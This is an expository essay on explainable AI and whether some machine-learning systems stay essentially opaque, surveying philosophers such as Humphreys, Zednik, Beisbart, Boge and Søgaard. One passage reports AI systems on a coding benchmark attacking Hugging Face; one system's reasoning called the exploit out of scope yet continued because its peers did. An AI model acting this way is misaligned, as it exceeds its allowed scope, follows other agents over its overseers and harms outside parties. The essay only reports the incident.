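# Limits of explanation: do some machine-learning systems stay opaque whatever technique is applied?

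## Why a system whose every number can be read may still be opaque

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the study of how to explain what machine-learning systems do. A machine-learning system is a program that gets its behaviour from data rather than from instructions written by a programmer. Its developers can normally read every number in the system's file and follow each step of arithmetic while it runs, but often they still cannot explain why it gave one output and not another.

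Opacity usually means that an agent lacks the knowledge it needs to explain how a system works or why it gave an output. The agent is whoever seeks the explanation, whether a person, a group or another machine, and has limited time, memory, computation and concepts. An XAI technique is any method of analysing a machine-learning system that helps an agent explain the system's behaviour. Many such techniques now exist, and they let people answer questions that nobody could answer before. It is still unclear whether some systems will stay opaque whatever technique is applied.

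### Weights, activations and training

Most of the systems in question are neural networks. A network consists of small units, often called neurons, in layers. Each unit does one modest piece of arithmetic, which the Stanford lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* set out as follows. The unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight for that input. It adds up the products, adds one further number (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function. The result is the unit's activation:

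activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for f leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The activations of one layer become the inputs of the next, until the last layer produces the output. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

Developers choose the number and kind of layers, the learning procedure and the data, but training sets the weights. It runs the network on examples, measures the error, and changes every weight slightly to reduce it, in proportion to the slope of the error with respect to that weight (textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks*). After enough examples the network does the task. In an image network, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, the early layers might detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers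 might combine these into faces or objects. Training produces the edge detectors without an engineer designing them. Alex Mallen of the safety organisation Redwood Research, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), describes the work as "sort of growing" a system. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

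### A loan network with nine numbers

The philosopher Carlos Zednik uses a loan-risk system as his running example in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019). The system takes an applicant's income, date of birth and home address and returns a risk value, where 0.794 means a relatively high risk. An invented version, small enough to work through by hand, shows what we can and can't learn from the weights.

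Let the miniature have two inputs. Income is 1 if the applicant earns more than the bank's typical customer and 0 otherwise. Address is 1 for the city centre and 0 for anywhere else. Suppose that two groups of past applicants tended to default: low earners in the centre and high earners outside it. A network with two hidden units (units between input and output) can reproduce this pattern:

h₁ = max(0, income + address)

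h₂ = max(0, income + address − 1)

risk = σ(2.7h₁ − 5.4h₂ − 1.35)

Here σ is the sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Six weights and three biases determine everything the network does, and there are only four possible applicants.

| Income | Address | h₁ | h₂ | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low (0) | outside (0) | 0 | 0 | 0.206 |
| high (1) | outside (0) | 1 | 0 | 0.794 |
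| low (0) | centre (1) | 1 | 0 | 0.794 |
| high (1) | centre (1) | 2 | 1 | 0.206 |

No single weight shows whether a high income counts for or against an applicant. Income enters both hidden units with the same weight, +1. It raises the risk through h₁ and lowers it through h₂, and the address determines which effect is larger. In the centre, a higher income lowers the risk from 0.794 to 0.206. Outside the centre, the same change in income does the reverse. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or, and it is the simplest yes-or-no function that a network without a hidden layer cannot compute, as the course text *The XOR Problem* proves. The network therefore needs a hidden layer to represent the interaction, and once it has one, nobody can interpret a weight on its own.

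This network is hardly opaque, since anyone can fill in the four rows and see that the risk is high when exactly one of the two conditions holds. But this means checking every case, and with thirty yes-or-no inputs the table would have more than a billion rows. The networks behind current language models have billions of weights and take whole documents as input. At that size, full access to the numbers guarantees only that someone can rerun the calculation. Zednik points out that developers typically have all the values, yet are often the first to ask for an explanation.

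People who ask for an explanation usually want a description above the level of single weights. In Zednik's fuller version of the example, the system combines its inputs into categories that nobody defined. He supposes, for illustration, that one of them roughly matches the character trait "foolhardy". The system might put an applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme in that category, even if a bank employee saw nothing unusual about them. An engineer who knew about the category could explain the high risk value and perhaps correct it. Having only the weights would not let the engineer do either, even though the category consists entirely of the weights and what they compute.

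The table also gives no reason why low earners in the centre should count as risky, and more computing power would not supply one. Rents there may use up their pay, or the address may stand in for something the bank has no right to use, such as the applicant's place of birth. The nine numbers are the same either way, so someone has to examine the training data and the world it came from to find out which it is. Zednik illustrates the point with an old and probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks. It sorted the pictures correctly, but it did so by tracking the weather, because the friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud.

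### What each family of techniques is for

These examples involve different questions, which Zednik sorts using a scheme from David Marr, whose account of explanation has long been influential in cognitive science. The questions are what a system does (which outputs go with which inputs), why it does it (which regularity in the world its behaviour tracks), how it gets from input to output, and where in the hardware this happens. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) adds a distinction that applies to each of these questions, between explaining a whole model and explaining a single outcome. The main families of technique differ mostly in which of these questions they address.

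Input attribution scores how much each part of a particular input contributed to the output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap. One standard method works backwards from the output, dividing responsibility for it layer by layer until every pixel has a share. A heatmap for the tank network would probably have highlighted the clouds. That would also explain why the network gave its output, but only because people can recognise clouds.

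A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the system, often only for inputs close to the one at issue. The best-known method, LIME, fits a linear surrogate of this kind. This gives a rough answer to the what-question by providing a simple rule that describes the system's behaviour on similar cases. For the miniature loan network, a surrogate built on applicants in the centre would show income lowering the risk, while one built on applicants outside the centre would show income raising the risk. Each surrogate would be accurate for its own group but wrong about the network as a whole.

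A probe is a small secondary model that researchers train to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations, so that they can test whether the information is present at a given point. Zednik describes a study of networks that evaluate bracketed sums such as 5−((2−3)+7). If such a network finished each bracket before moving on, it should hold −1 after reading the 3; if it kept a running total and flipped signs as needed, it should hold 6. The probes' readings fitted the running total better. The researchers had to think of both strategies beforehand, which is the standing weakness of the method.

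Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get around that weakness by breaking a network's internal activity into features. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for some property of the input or task. Single neurons are poor candidates for features because many of them become active for several unrelated things. A leading hypothesis, superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by keeping each feature inactive most of the time. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes it as an unsupervised probe, meaning that nobody specifies which properties to look for. It is used to look for the properties the network represents, including ones that no researcher had in mind.

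Mechanistic interpretability explains a network by the causal steps inside it. Researchers in this field look for circuits, which are parts of a network, with their connections, that they say each carry out one identifiable computation. To find a circuit, they alter something inside the network and measure the effect on the output, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) explains is how they establish cause and effect. A circuit may describe how the network handles a whole task or, in what *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution graph, a single prompt. The steps it shows can be strange. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face. A person might do this by simple carrying, but the network used Fourier transforms, the mathematics of waves, which researchers understood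 only in retrospect.

Finally, one can read the system's own account. Many recent language models write out intermediate steps in ordinary prose before their answer, and these can be very informative. In July 2026, AI systems from OpenAI that were supposed to be solving a coding benchmark attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. According to Axios, investigators later found that one of the systems had classed the exploit as out of scope in its written reasoning, then justified carrying on because its peers were doing it. But the account is itself an output of the network, and it may or may not match the computation that produced it. Faithfulness is the match between an explanation and what the system does, or how it does it. Google DeepMind presents its interpretability tools partly as a way to catch discrepancies between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state.

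### The footnote that leaves the question open

None of this settles whether any system must stay opaque, a question Zednik takes up in a footnote. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had called opacity essential when an agent, given its nature, cannot remove it. Zednik reads "cannot" in a practical sense, as depending on the agent's limited time, money and computing power, so a technique that uses those resources better can "reduce the scope of the impossible". He allows that some systems may stay opaque even under the most powerful techniques, but declines to say which, since his aim is to work out how the systems that can become transparent should become so.

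That was a reasonable place to stop. *Solving the Black Box Problem* went online in 2019 and into a journal issue in June 2021, and the networks it discusses classify handwritten digits, generate pictures of churches and do bracketed sums. But the footnote combines two possibilities that call for different responses. A system's residual opacity is whatever an agent still cannot explain about it after using the best available techniques. This opacity might shrink with every better method and faster computer, in which case explaining the rest is work still to be done. Or part of it might be permanent, and then it would help to know which part, and for whom.

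Whether a system is opaque depends on the person, because people need different things from the same system. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) that one should always ask to whom a system is interpretable, and Zednik takes his list of stakeholders from them. The loan system has six: the creators who build it, the operators who type in the data, the executors who act on the risk value, the decision-subjects who apply for loans, the data-subjects whose past records trained it, and the examiners who audit it. An operator may need to know only the right format for a date of birth, so the system can be fully transparent to that operator even if it is opaque to an engineer.

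If residual opacity keeps shrinking, better XAI techniques are a sensible way for creators to find and repair faults. If part of it is permanent, they may do better to build a different kind of system or rely on testing. The large laboratories seem to be pursuing the techniques for now. Axios reports that every frontier lab has a team working out what its own AI is doing.

Examiners have to decide what they can reasonably demand. An auditor who wants to know whether the loan system links foreign birth to high risk needs an explanation or an acceptable substitute. If no explanation is possible, insisting on one amounts to banning the system. People who investigate accidents involving language models face a similar difficulty. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, compares them with the engineers who reconstruct plane crashes from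 flight recorders and wreckage, but notes that language models have no equivalent of a flight recorder. Investigators can often establish that a model's output contributed to a failure, but it is much less certain that they can say which instructions or internal states caused that output.

Decision-subjects have the least control over any of this. European data protection law may entitle a rejected applicant to know which factors led to the rejection, although lawyers dispute how much it guarantees. Zednik suggests that where an explanation is too technical for the applicant, society could rely on intermediaries, such as an expert witness who understands the system and testifies in court. That would protect the applicant as long as some expert can explain the decision, but not if the system stays opaque to everyone.

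## Essential opacity: what an agent cannot come to know

Most of the debate about permanent opacity starts from two definitions that Humphreys (2009) developed for computer simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is opaque to an agent X at a time t if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. It is essentially opaque to X if X cannot know all of those elements, "given the nature of X". On Zednik's reading, an element is epistemically relevant if the agent can cite it to explain some other element or the output.

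Humphreys held that simulations are essentially opaque to people because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or team to follow in practice. Only his first definition of opacity depends on time. San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that a process may be opaque to someone today and transparent next month, after enough study. Essential opacity depends on capacities that stay fixed, so study doesn't remove it.

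Two programs show that opacity depends on which elements count as relevant. The first is part of the proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Beisbart (2021) recounts in *Opacity thought through* that Appel and Haken's proof needed a computer to show that more than 1,000 configurations each have a property called reducibility. Nobody could show this by hand in a reasonable time. Mathematicians know what the program is for, but it has too many steps for them to check.

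The other program is short. It takes three whole numbers, a, b and c. If b is less than 3, it first subtracts 1 from a. It then takes k, the b-th entry in the list 0, 3, 2, 5, 0, 3, 5, 1, 4, 6, 2, 4, and works out

a + ⌊a/4⌋ − ⌊a/100⌋ + ⌊a/400⌋ + k + c

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Its output is the remainder when this sum is divided by 7. For 1969, 7 and 20 the sum is 2,471, which is exactly 353 sevens, so the output is 0. Suppose someone finds this program, without comments, among a dead programmer's files, and nobody can tell what it is for. (It gives the day of the week for year a, month b and day c, with Sunday as 0. The first Moon landing was on a Sunday.)

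If the relevant elements are the computational steps, as Humphreys takes them to be for simulations, the map program is essentially opaque to every human being, but the found program is not opaque at all, since anyone can do the sum on paper. The second verdict seems wrong, because the people puzzling over the found program know every step but not what the program is for. If its purpose also counts as a relevant element, the program is opaque to them, though not essentially, because someone may still realise that it has to do with calendars.

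### What "impossible" rules out

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, tried to make the definitions more exact by treating a computation as a justification, meaning an argument from premises to a conclusion, whose steps are the relevant elements. An agent may fail to know the steps because she lacks access to them, for instance when the machine generates and discards them faster than she can follow. Even with full access, she may be unable to survey the steps, that is, to check each one against a set of rules. A justification is surveyable if it is finite in length and the agent can check it in finite time. The length at which a justification becomes too long to survey depends on the agent.

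In their final wording, a process is opaque when X "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all the steps. Read literally, this requires both failures, so the map program's run would not be opaque to someone who had a complete printout of it but could not check it. Their argument needs only one failure, so it is better to read the "and" as an "or".

What counts as one step also depends on what the agent already knows. Someone who understands a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits, may treat it as a single step. Durán and Formanek imagine a programmer who knows the basic circuits of her computer and writes a "hello world" program in machine code. The program's run is not opaque to her, because she can justify every step. Every step of the found program can be justified too, so their account also does not capture what is puzzling about it.

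If steps are counted this way, XAI techniques can reduce their number. Julian Newman thinks that well-designed software is not opaque at all, because engineers build it from modules they can understand and correct one at a time. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides details on purpose. A trained network has no designed modules, but if a researcher finds a circuit in it and describes it correctly, other people can then treat that circuit as one step, much as they do with the half-adder.

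Durán and Formanek consider what "impossible" could mean in the definition of essential opacity. If it means logically impossible, hardly anything is essentially opaque, since someone could check every step of a very long computation without contradiction. A metaphysical reading needs a theory of the agent's essence, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle, and they think any boundary drawn this way would be dogmatic. A physical reading needs a particular physical theory, because Newtonian and relativistic physics allow different things. They settle for what they call a common-sense reading, on which a thing is impossible if nobody could do it with finite time, space and mental capacity. They still think scientists can be justified in trusting an essentially opaque computation if it is reliable, a position they call computational reliabilism.

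The common-sense reading suits scientific practice, but it makes the boundary hard to locate. Durán and Formanek quote a later remark by Humphreys that people can no more be given unbounded memory in principle than they can see atoms. But the map program needs only a limited amount of memory, more than a person with a pencil has and less than a person with a computer has. Beisbart notes the philosopher Paul Teller's objection that Appel and Haken did survey all their configurations, with the help of a computer. Whether the map program is essentially opaque therefore depends on whether a mathematician with a computer is still the same X, and the phrase "given the nature of X" leaves this open. Current usage is no stricter. The blog Crooked Timber (2026) uses "Humphreys opacity" for an inability to survey the steps "in a timely manner", and sets aside whether the cause is physical reality or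 a cost-benefit choice.

### How the unexplained part shrinks and grows

Zednik expects better techniques to shrink what is impossible for an agent, and a little notation makes this exact. Take an agent A, a toolkit T of XAI techniques that A can use, a standard E that an answer must meet to count as an explanation, and a stock S of systems. What A cannot explain is the set

R(A, T, E, S) = { (s, q) : s is in S, q is a question about s, and A cannot answer q to standard E using T }

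The members of R are pairs, because an agent may be able to answer one question about a system but not another. For the people who found the weekday program, "what is it for?" is inside R, but "how does it get from input to output?" is not.

If A gains a technique and loses none, R either shrinks or stays the same, because A can always ignore the new technique and explain whatever it could explain before. This is a point about what A can explain. A misleading heatmap might still leave A with more false beliefs than it had without one. If new systems enter S, R either grows or stays the same, since all the old unexplained pairs are still there. When both happen at once, R can go either way. Some invented numbers show how:

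| Stage | Pairs in total | Explained | Unexplained | Share unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old systems, old toolkit | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Old systems, better toolkit | 100 | 85 | 15 | 15% |
| Old and new systems, better toolkit | 300 | 205 | 95 | 32% |

The better toolkit explains most of the pairs that the old one could not, as well as 120 of the 200 new pairs, yet the number of unexplained pairs has more than doubled since the start. This growth is therefore not evidence that explanation has reached a limit. Steady progress on older systems doesn't count against a limit either, because the remaining pairs may be impossible to explain. A stricter standard E would also enlarge R, even if the systems and techniques stayed the same.

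Someone who says that there will always be opaque systems may mean either of two things:

- For every toolkit, some system stays opaque: ∀T ∃s Opaque(s, T).
- Some one system stays opaque under every toolkit: ∃s ∀T Opaque(s, T).

The second claim implies the first, but not vice versa. Suppose there is an endless series of systems, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the n-th toolkit explains exactly the first n of them. Every toolkit then leaves some systems opaque, starting with system n + 1, but no system stays opaque under every toolkit, because the n-th toolkit explains system n.

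Only the second claim describes permanent residual opacity. Zednik's concession about the most powerful techniques could be either claim, depending on whether he means the most powerful available at the time or the most powerful possible.

The two claims are equivalent if the list of systems and questions is finite and A can combine toolkits freely. If each pair on the list can be explained by some toolkit, A can combine those toolkits into one that explains every pair. So if every toolkit leaves something unexplained, at least one pair cannot be explained by any of them. The claims can differ only if new systems keep arriving without end, or if A cannot learn or run so many techniques together. An argument for the first claim is therefore of little use to an auditor examining one deployed model, since it may apply only to models that nobody has built yet.

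Both claims keep the agent fixed. With X as the agent, the second claim is essential opacity in Humphreys's sense, as long as using a new technique doesn't change X's nature.

### Knowing the steps without understanding the result

Beisbart thinks that the earlier definitions leave out much of what people mean by opacity. He argues that Humphreys faces a dilemma about the size of a simulation's elements. If the elements are large, such as the state of a simulated climate at each date, there are few of them and a scientist may well know them all, so the simulation isn't opaque. If they are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each addition matters. He grants that Durán and Formanek avoid the dilemma, because nobody can check a whole simulation by hand, however it is divided up. But he says they have only redescribed the familiar problem of verification,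 that of making sure a program solves its equations correctly. Engineers usually deal with that by running the program on problems whose answers they already know.

Beisbart's counterexample is "super-scientist Susan", who knows and has checked every relevant computation in a simulation. She knows that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next. According to Beisbart, she may still not grasp that the first fact is part of the reason for the second, and she may be unable to work out what would have happened if a step had gone wrong. The first claim is hard to accept for a single step, because checking a step means applying the rule that connects it to the previous one. It is much more plausible for a chain of a million steps, since someone could check every step and still not know which starting conditions affected the result.

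Beisbart therefore defines opacity as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. A method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have just set it up and applied it find it difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose. Knowing why can be fairly easy. HadCM3, a climate model of the British Met Office, predicted that the global sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist can know why the model gave this figure if she knows its starting state and equations, and knows that the program solves the equations well enough. To understand why, she must also be able to reason about similar cases, for instance by working out what change in the model's treatment of clouds would have given 0.32 metres.

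She could find out by running the model again with different clouds, an objection to which Beisbart gives the most attention. His main reply is that each run takes too much computing time. He cites about four hours of processor time for one simulated month in a low-resolution version of HadCM3, a rate at which a simulated century takes 200 days. As computers get faster, opacity of this kind should decrease. That is consistent with his account, which defines opacity in terms of difficulty because opacity defined as impossibility could never be overcome. His account therefore cannot by itself show that any opacity is permanent.

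On this account the map program is quite opaque. Mathematicians can know that it reported success because every configuration was reducible and the program worked, but it is much harder for them to say what would have made a configuration fail. A short program can be opaque in the same way. Beisbart's example is Conway's Game of Life, which has very simple rules but produces results that people find very hard to understand.

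The found program is a harder case for Beisbart. Its finders can easily reason about similar cases: if c goes up by one, so does the output, except that 6 is followed by 0. But Beisbart assumes that the scientists know the variables and the model that the program implements. The finders don't know that a is a year, so his definition doesn't really cover their situation. His assumption is safe for climate simulations, because scientists chose the variables, but it fails for the inside of a trained neural network, where nobody chose what a given activation should stand for.

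San Pedro also thinks that opacity comes in degrees, but he adds a floor, set by the agent's nature, below which it cannot fall. His example is a swinging pendulum of length L. If θ is the angle from the vertical and g the acceleration due to gravity, the pendulum obeys

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

which a computer solves numerically. For small swings sin θ is almost equal to θ, and with that replacement the equation has a simple solution, θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t), where θ₀ is the largest angle. Anyone with the standard mathematics can follow the derivation. San Pedro concludes that simulations are not necessarily opaque to people, since experts can sometimes turn an opaque one into a transparent one.

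He himself worries that the opacity may only have moved from the computer into the expert's judgement. A simpler problem is that the transparent formula applies only to small swings. If the pendulum swings 90 degrees to each side, its true period is about 18% longer than the formula gives. In the notation above, R no longer contains the question about small swings but still contains the one about large swings. Large swings have an exact solution in terms of elliptic functions, so whether they seem to need a computer depends partly on which functions a person has learned to use. A limit that seems to come from someone's nature may therefore sometimes come from a gap in their education.

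The same could be true of the map program if someone finds a much shorter proof. San Pedro would count the found program as transparent, because he equates transparency with low complexity.

### Opacity for any agent whatever

All of these accounts attribute opacity to some limit of the agent. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) criticises accounts that appeal to a lack of technical skill, a failure to follow good practice, or the agent's nature. He argues that they leave out some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning, because some cases neither arise from the agent's limits nor vary with them. He calls these cases agent-neutral and agent-independent.

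The source of opacity is distinct from its cure. It makes some sense to say that the four-colour proof's opacity comes from the program, since the number of configurations is the same for every reader. But a mathematician who worked a billion times faster could check the proof, so its opacity also depends on the agent's limits. The found program suits Alvarado's view better, because extra speed and memory would not help its finders work out what it is for. Even so, it is not opaque to someone who recognises the rule for leap years in it. Its opacity therefore depends on what an agent knows, though not on how much the agent can compute.

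Showing that some opacity doesn't depend on the agent at all requires considering every possible agent. Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, do this with a notion of fundamental opacity, whose definition, as Beisbart notes, quantifies over agents. The demon, imagined by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is an intellect that knows the exact state of the world and all its laws, and can calculate everything that follows. Opacity that would remain even for such an agent is fundamental, while opacity that would disappear is contingent, because it comes from limits that people happen to have.

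Boge and Grünke apply the distinction to high-energy physics, where physicists use simulations to predict what a detector should record and deep learning to separate signs of new particles from background data. They conclude that a fundamental kind of opacity exists, but they classify the opacity associated with simulations and with machine learning as contingent. Opacity in simulations comes from complexity, while opacity in machine learning comes from the method of learning, so the two need different remedies, and physicists can overcome both to some extent. Boge and Grünke also think that every kind of opacity they identify is continuous with opacity in science done without computers. Boge has since argued that AI systems seem to have a further dimension of opacity unique to them.

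If the opacity of machine learning is contingent, some conceivable agent could overcome it. It could still be permanent for humans, though, and most people who worry about opaque AI are worried about whether humans can understand it.

The demon would have no trouble with the map program. Whether it could understand the purpose of the found program depends on what it may look at. Laplace's demon knows the state of the whole world, including the programmer's past and everyone's calendars, so it knows the purpose as well. A demon that had only the code would know the output for every input and the effect of every possible change, but it would have no reason to think that the numbers were dates. Similarly, a demon that had only the nine numbers of the loan network would not know why the address matters.

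Even the demon may be limited in what it can calculate. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that many physicists, though not all, think Turing machines set the limits of calculation for any "computer, human or demon". (A Turing machine is Alan Turing's simple model, from 1936, of calculation by fixed rules.) If they are right, the demon cannot answer questions that no algorithm can settle. It can still work out any individual output of a network that runs for a fixed number of steps, by doing the arithmetic.

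In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif traces the gap between a program and its purpose to the generality of computers. All computer programs use the same few elementary operations, so inspecting those operations does not reveal which larger task they serve. Quite different sets of operations can also carry out the same task. Each strut in a scale model of a bridge stands for a strut in the bridge, but a single addition in a computer model doesn't stand for any part of it. People can connect the computer model with the bridge only at a higher level, by interpreting the output. Greif allows an exception where the thing modelled is itself some kind of computation. Otherwise, he thinks this opacity is harder to resolve than opacity due to complexity, perhaps impossible to resolve, and present even when every step is simple.

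This account fits the found program best. The map program is opaque only because it is complex, and XAI techniques might reduce that problem, but no analysis of the found program's code alone could establish what the program is for. That opacity need not be permanent, because people can look at more than the code. Greif counts opacity as essential only so far as an agent has no realistic means of getting past its constraints, and the finders might come across the programmer's diary. A trained network has no such diary, so evidence about what its internal variables stand for has to come from the training data and from experiments.

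## Three things that can stay opaque: the computation, what was learned, and the training

Zednik's tank network can be opaque in several ways at once. Suppose its engineers have all the weights and can recompute its output for any photograph, but haven't noticed that it classifies photographs by the weather. Even after somebody notices, they cannot explain why training produced a network that uses the weather, since the shape of the tanks would have sorted the training photographs just as well.

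An XAI technique may therefore remove one kind of opacity without reducing another. Philosophers have classified these kinds in different ways.

### Algorithm, code and run

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency in scientific software in general. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out, and structural transparency means knowing how the code carries it out. Run transparency means knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. For instance, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and nobody could find that fault by studying the algorithm or the code.

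Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. Someone can, like Beisbart's super-scientist Susan, trace every step and still not understand the result. Creel therefore disagrees with Humphreys, who suggested that people who can break a program down into acceptable steps also gain its explicit algorithm.

The engineers of the tank network can follow every neuron's response to a photograph, so they have much of the structural knowledge, but they don't know what rule the neurons together carry out. Creel would say that they lack functional transparency. She adds in a note that a machine-learning system contains two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one the system learns. The engineers know only the one that guides the learning.

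Run transparency also covers the data. Creel's example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same crimes, the arrest records will bias the scores, and inspecting the code will not reveal the bias. For the tank network, the equivalent fact is that all the photos of friendly tanks were taken in sunshine.

### What the network learned

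Boge (2022) distinguishes two kinds of opacity in deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises how-opacity as concerning how a deep network learns, and what-opacity as concerning what it learns. Boge argues that the two are independent because researchers can reduce one without considering the other.

Boge's example of how-opacity is a study by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, who measured how much information each hidden layer carried during training. The layers first gained information about the desired output and then lost information about the input. Later work found that this result depends on which non-linear function the units use. The study matters to Boge because its data were dots on a sphere, which could have stood for almost anything, so it revealed nothing about what any network had learned about the world.

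He cites the physicists Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek on what-opacity. Their network looked for signs of a hypothetical particle in simulated data. They flattened the distribution of one physical quantity at a time, so that it no longer carried information, and measured how far the network's performance fell. For one version of the particle, removing the reconstructed mass alone reduced the network to guessing. For another, they also had to remove a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly off. They didn't need to know how the weights had changed during training.

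The engineers could do the same by adjusting all their photographs to equal brightness. If the network then did no better than chance, they would have found the cue, but they still would not know why the network learned to use it. They would also have to suspect brightness before they could test it. Chang and colleagues used simulated data that they already understood, and Boge expects much more difficulty when a network finds a regularity that is new to science.

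Boge thinks that what-opacity is special to deep learning. People who write a simulation start with concepts of the thing they are simulating, so their program already contains whatever makes a starting state lead to a result. A deep network has to learn the regularities from data. Boge cites a benchmark by Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson in which shallow networks and decision trees did much better when they were also given quantities that physicists had derived from the basic measurements. The deep network did well on the basic measurements alone and improved only modestly with the derived quantities, which suggests that it had already learned something equivalent.

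The computer scientist Anders Søgaard doubts that what-opacity is unique to deep networks. Experts often say that nobody can tell why other learning methods, such as large ensembles of models, predict what they do. If what-opacity is unique to deep networks, it must differ subtly from the opacity of these other methods, but Søgaard does not say how.

Boge's contrast distinguishes deep learning from simulations better than it does from other kinds of machine learning. A linear classifier given raw pixels could learn to add up their brightness, and its users might be just as unaware that it was classifying tank photos by the weather. The physics benchmark suggests that deep networks can find more complicated cues, which would make what-opacity worse in deep learning but not unique to it.

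In *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI* (ICML 2026), Gim uses Boge's division to criticise XAI. Gim argues that many existing methods mainly make the computation more visible and leave the structure of what the network learned "substantially unresolved". Strong trust based on explanation would need access to that structure, not just a record of reliable predictions. For example, if a heatmap of a tank photograph highlights the sky, the engineers know where the network's evidence lies, but the network might be responding to brightness, colour or the outlines of clouds.

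A heatmap can reveal more than this when people know what to look for. Boge describes a network that predicts the structure of proteins from their amino acids. Its developers used an attribution method and concluded that the network relied on smaller structures within the protein, for which biologists already had concepts. The amount of what-opacity a technique removes therefore depends partly on what its users know, and Gim's complaint is most convincing where they know little.

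Gim contrasts the computation with what was learned, whereas Boge defined how-opacity by the way a network changes in response to data. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, also pair the unknown features with the question of how a system "ultimately succeeds in predicting correct outputs", which sounds more like the computation than the training. Because "how" can refer to either, it is safer to treat the computation and the training as separate questions.

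### Size hides the inference, and history hides the training

Søgaard distinguishes opacity in a network's use from opacity in its training. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, the training data led to its parameters (its weights and biases). A doctor can justify a diagnosis in two similar ways, by pointing to a patch on an X-ray that looks like a tumour or by saying that past patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

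The three divisions line up roughly as follows:

| Question about the tank network | Creel | Boge | Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do the weights turn this photograph into a verdict? | structural | how, in the loose sense | inference |
| What does the network go by? | functional (learned algorithm) | what | inference |
| Why did training settle on the weather? | functional (learning algorithm) and run | how | training |

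Inference-opacity covers both the arithmetic and the cue, so engineers who know only that a network is inference-opaque can't tell which of the two they are missing. Søgaard classes both his kinds of opacity as functional opacity in Creel's sense. But to explain why training produced exactly these weights, the engineers would need run transparency, which here means knowing the starting weights and the order of the photographs in one particular run.

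Søgaard then asks which properties of deep networks are enough to make a model opaque. He tests each property by adding it to a model that everyone finds transparent and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. Removing the property from a deep network would prove less, since something else might keep the network opaque. His transparent models are small decision trees, made of nested if-then rules, and small Naive Bayes classifiers, which combine a separate probability for each input.

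He rejects three of the five properties that other writers have blamed for opacity. Naive Bayes works with continuous values, so continuity is not enough to make a system opaque. Small decision trees are non-linear, so non-linearity is not enough either. One of his trees separates red cylinders and blue boxes from red boxes and blue cylinders, the same exclusive-or pattern as in the loan network. He also rejects instrumentality, the use of internal variables that nobody has given a meaning, because people cope well with compound variables such as mass, which is volume times density.

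The remaining properties are size and incrementality. Size is enough for inference-opacity, because nobody can take in a decision tree with a million nested rules, but not for training-opacity, because each number in a huge Naive Bayes classifier is still a simple statistic of the data. Incrementality means learning from small batches, one after another. It is enough for training-opacity unless the order of the batches is guaranteed not to affect the result, so even a network with two parameters can be training-opaque. Incrementality doesn't affect inference-opacity, because a lucky random draw could produce the same weights without any training, and they would be just as hard to interpret.

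Søgaard's claim about size needs a qualification, because size makes a model opaque only if nobody has a shorter description that is accurate enough. A classifier that gives each of a million pixels the same weight has a million parameters, but we can explain it in one sentence by saying that it measures brightness. Søgaard also proposes, as a bold hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque. However, the weekday program is small and still puzzles the people who found it. The hypothesis is more plausible for models whose inputs people can already interpret.

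To reduce inference-opacity, Søgaard recommends approximating the network f with a smaller model g that minimises a weighted sum:

difference between f and g + λ × size of g

A larger λ favours a shorter but less faithful explanation. Researchers can remove 95% of the parameters from some networks with little loss of performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000. Heatmaps are much simpler, but he cites research that found existing ones unreliable.

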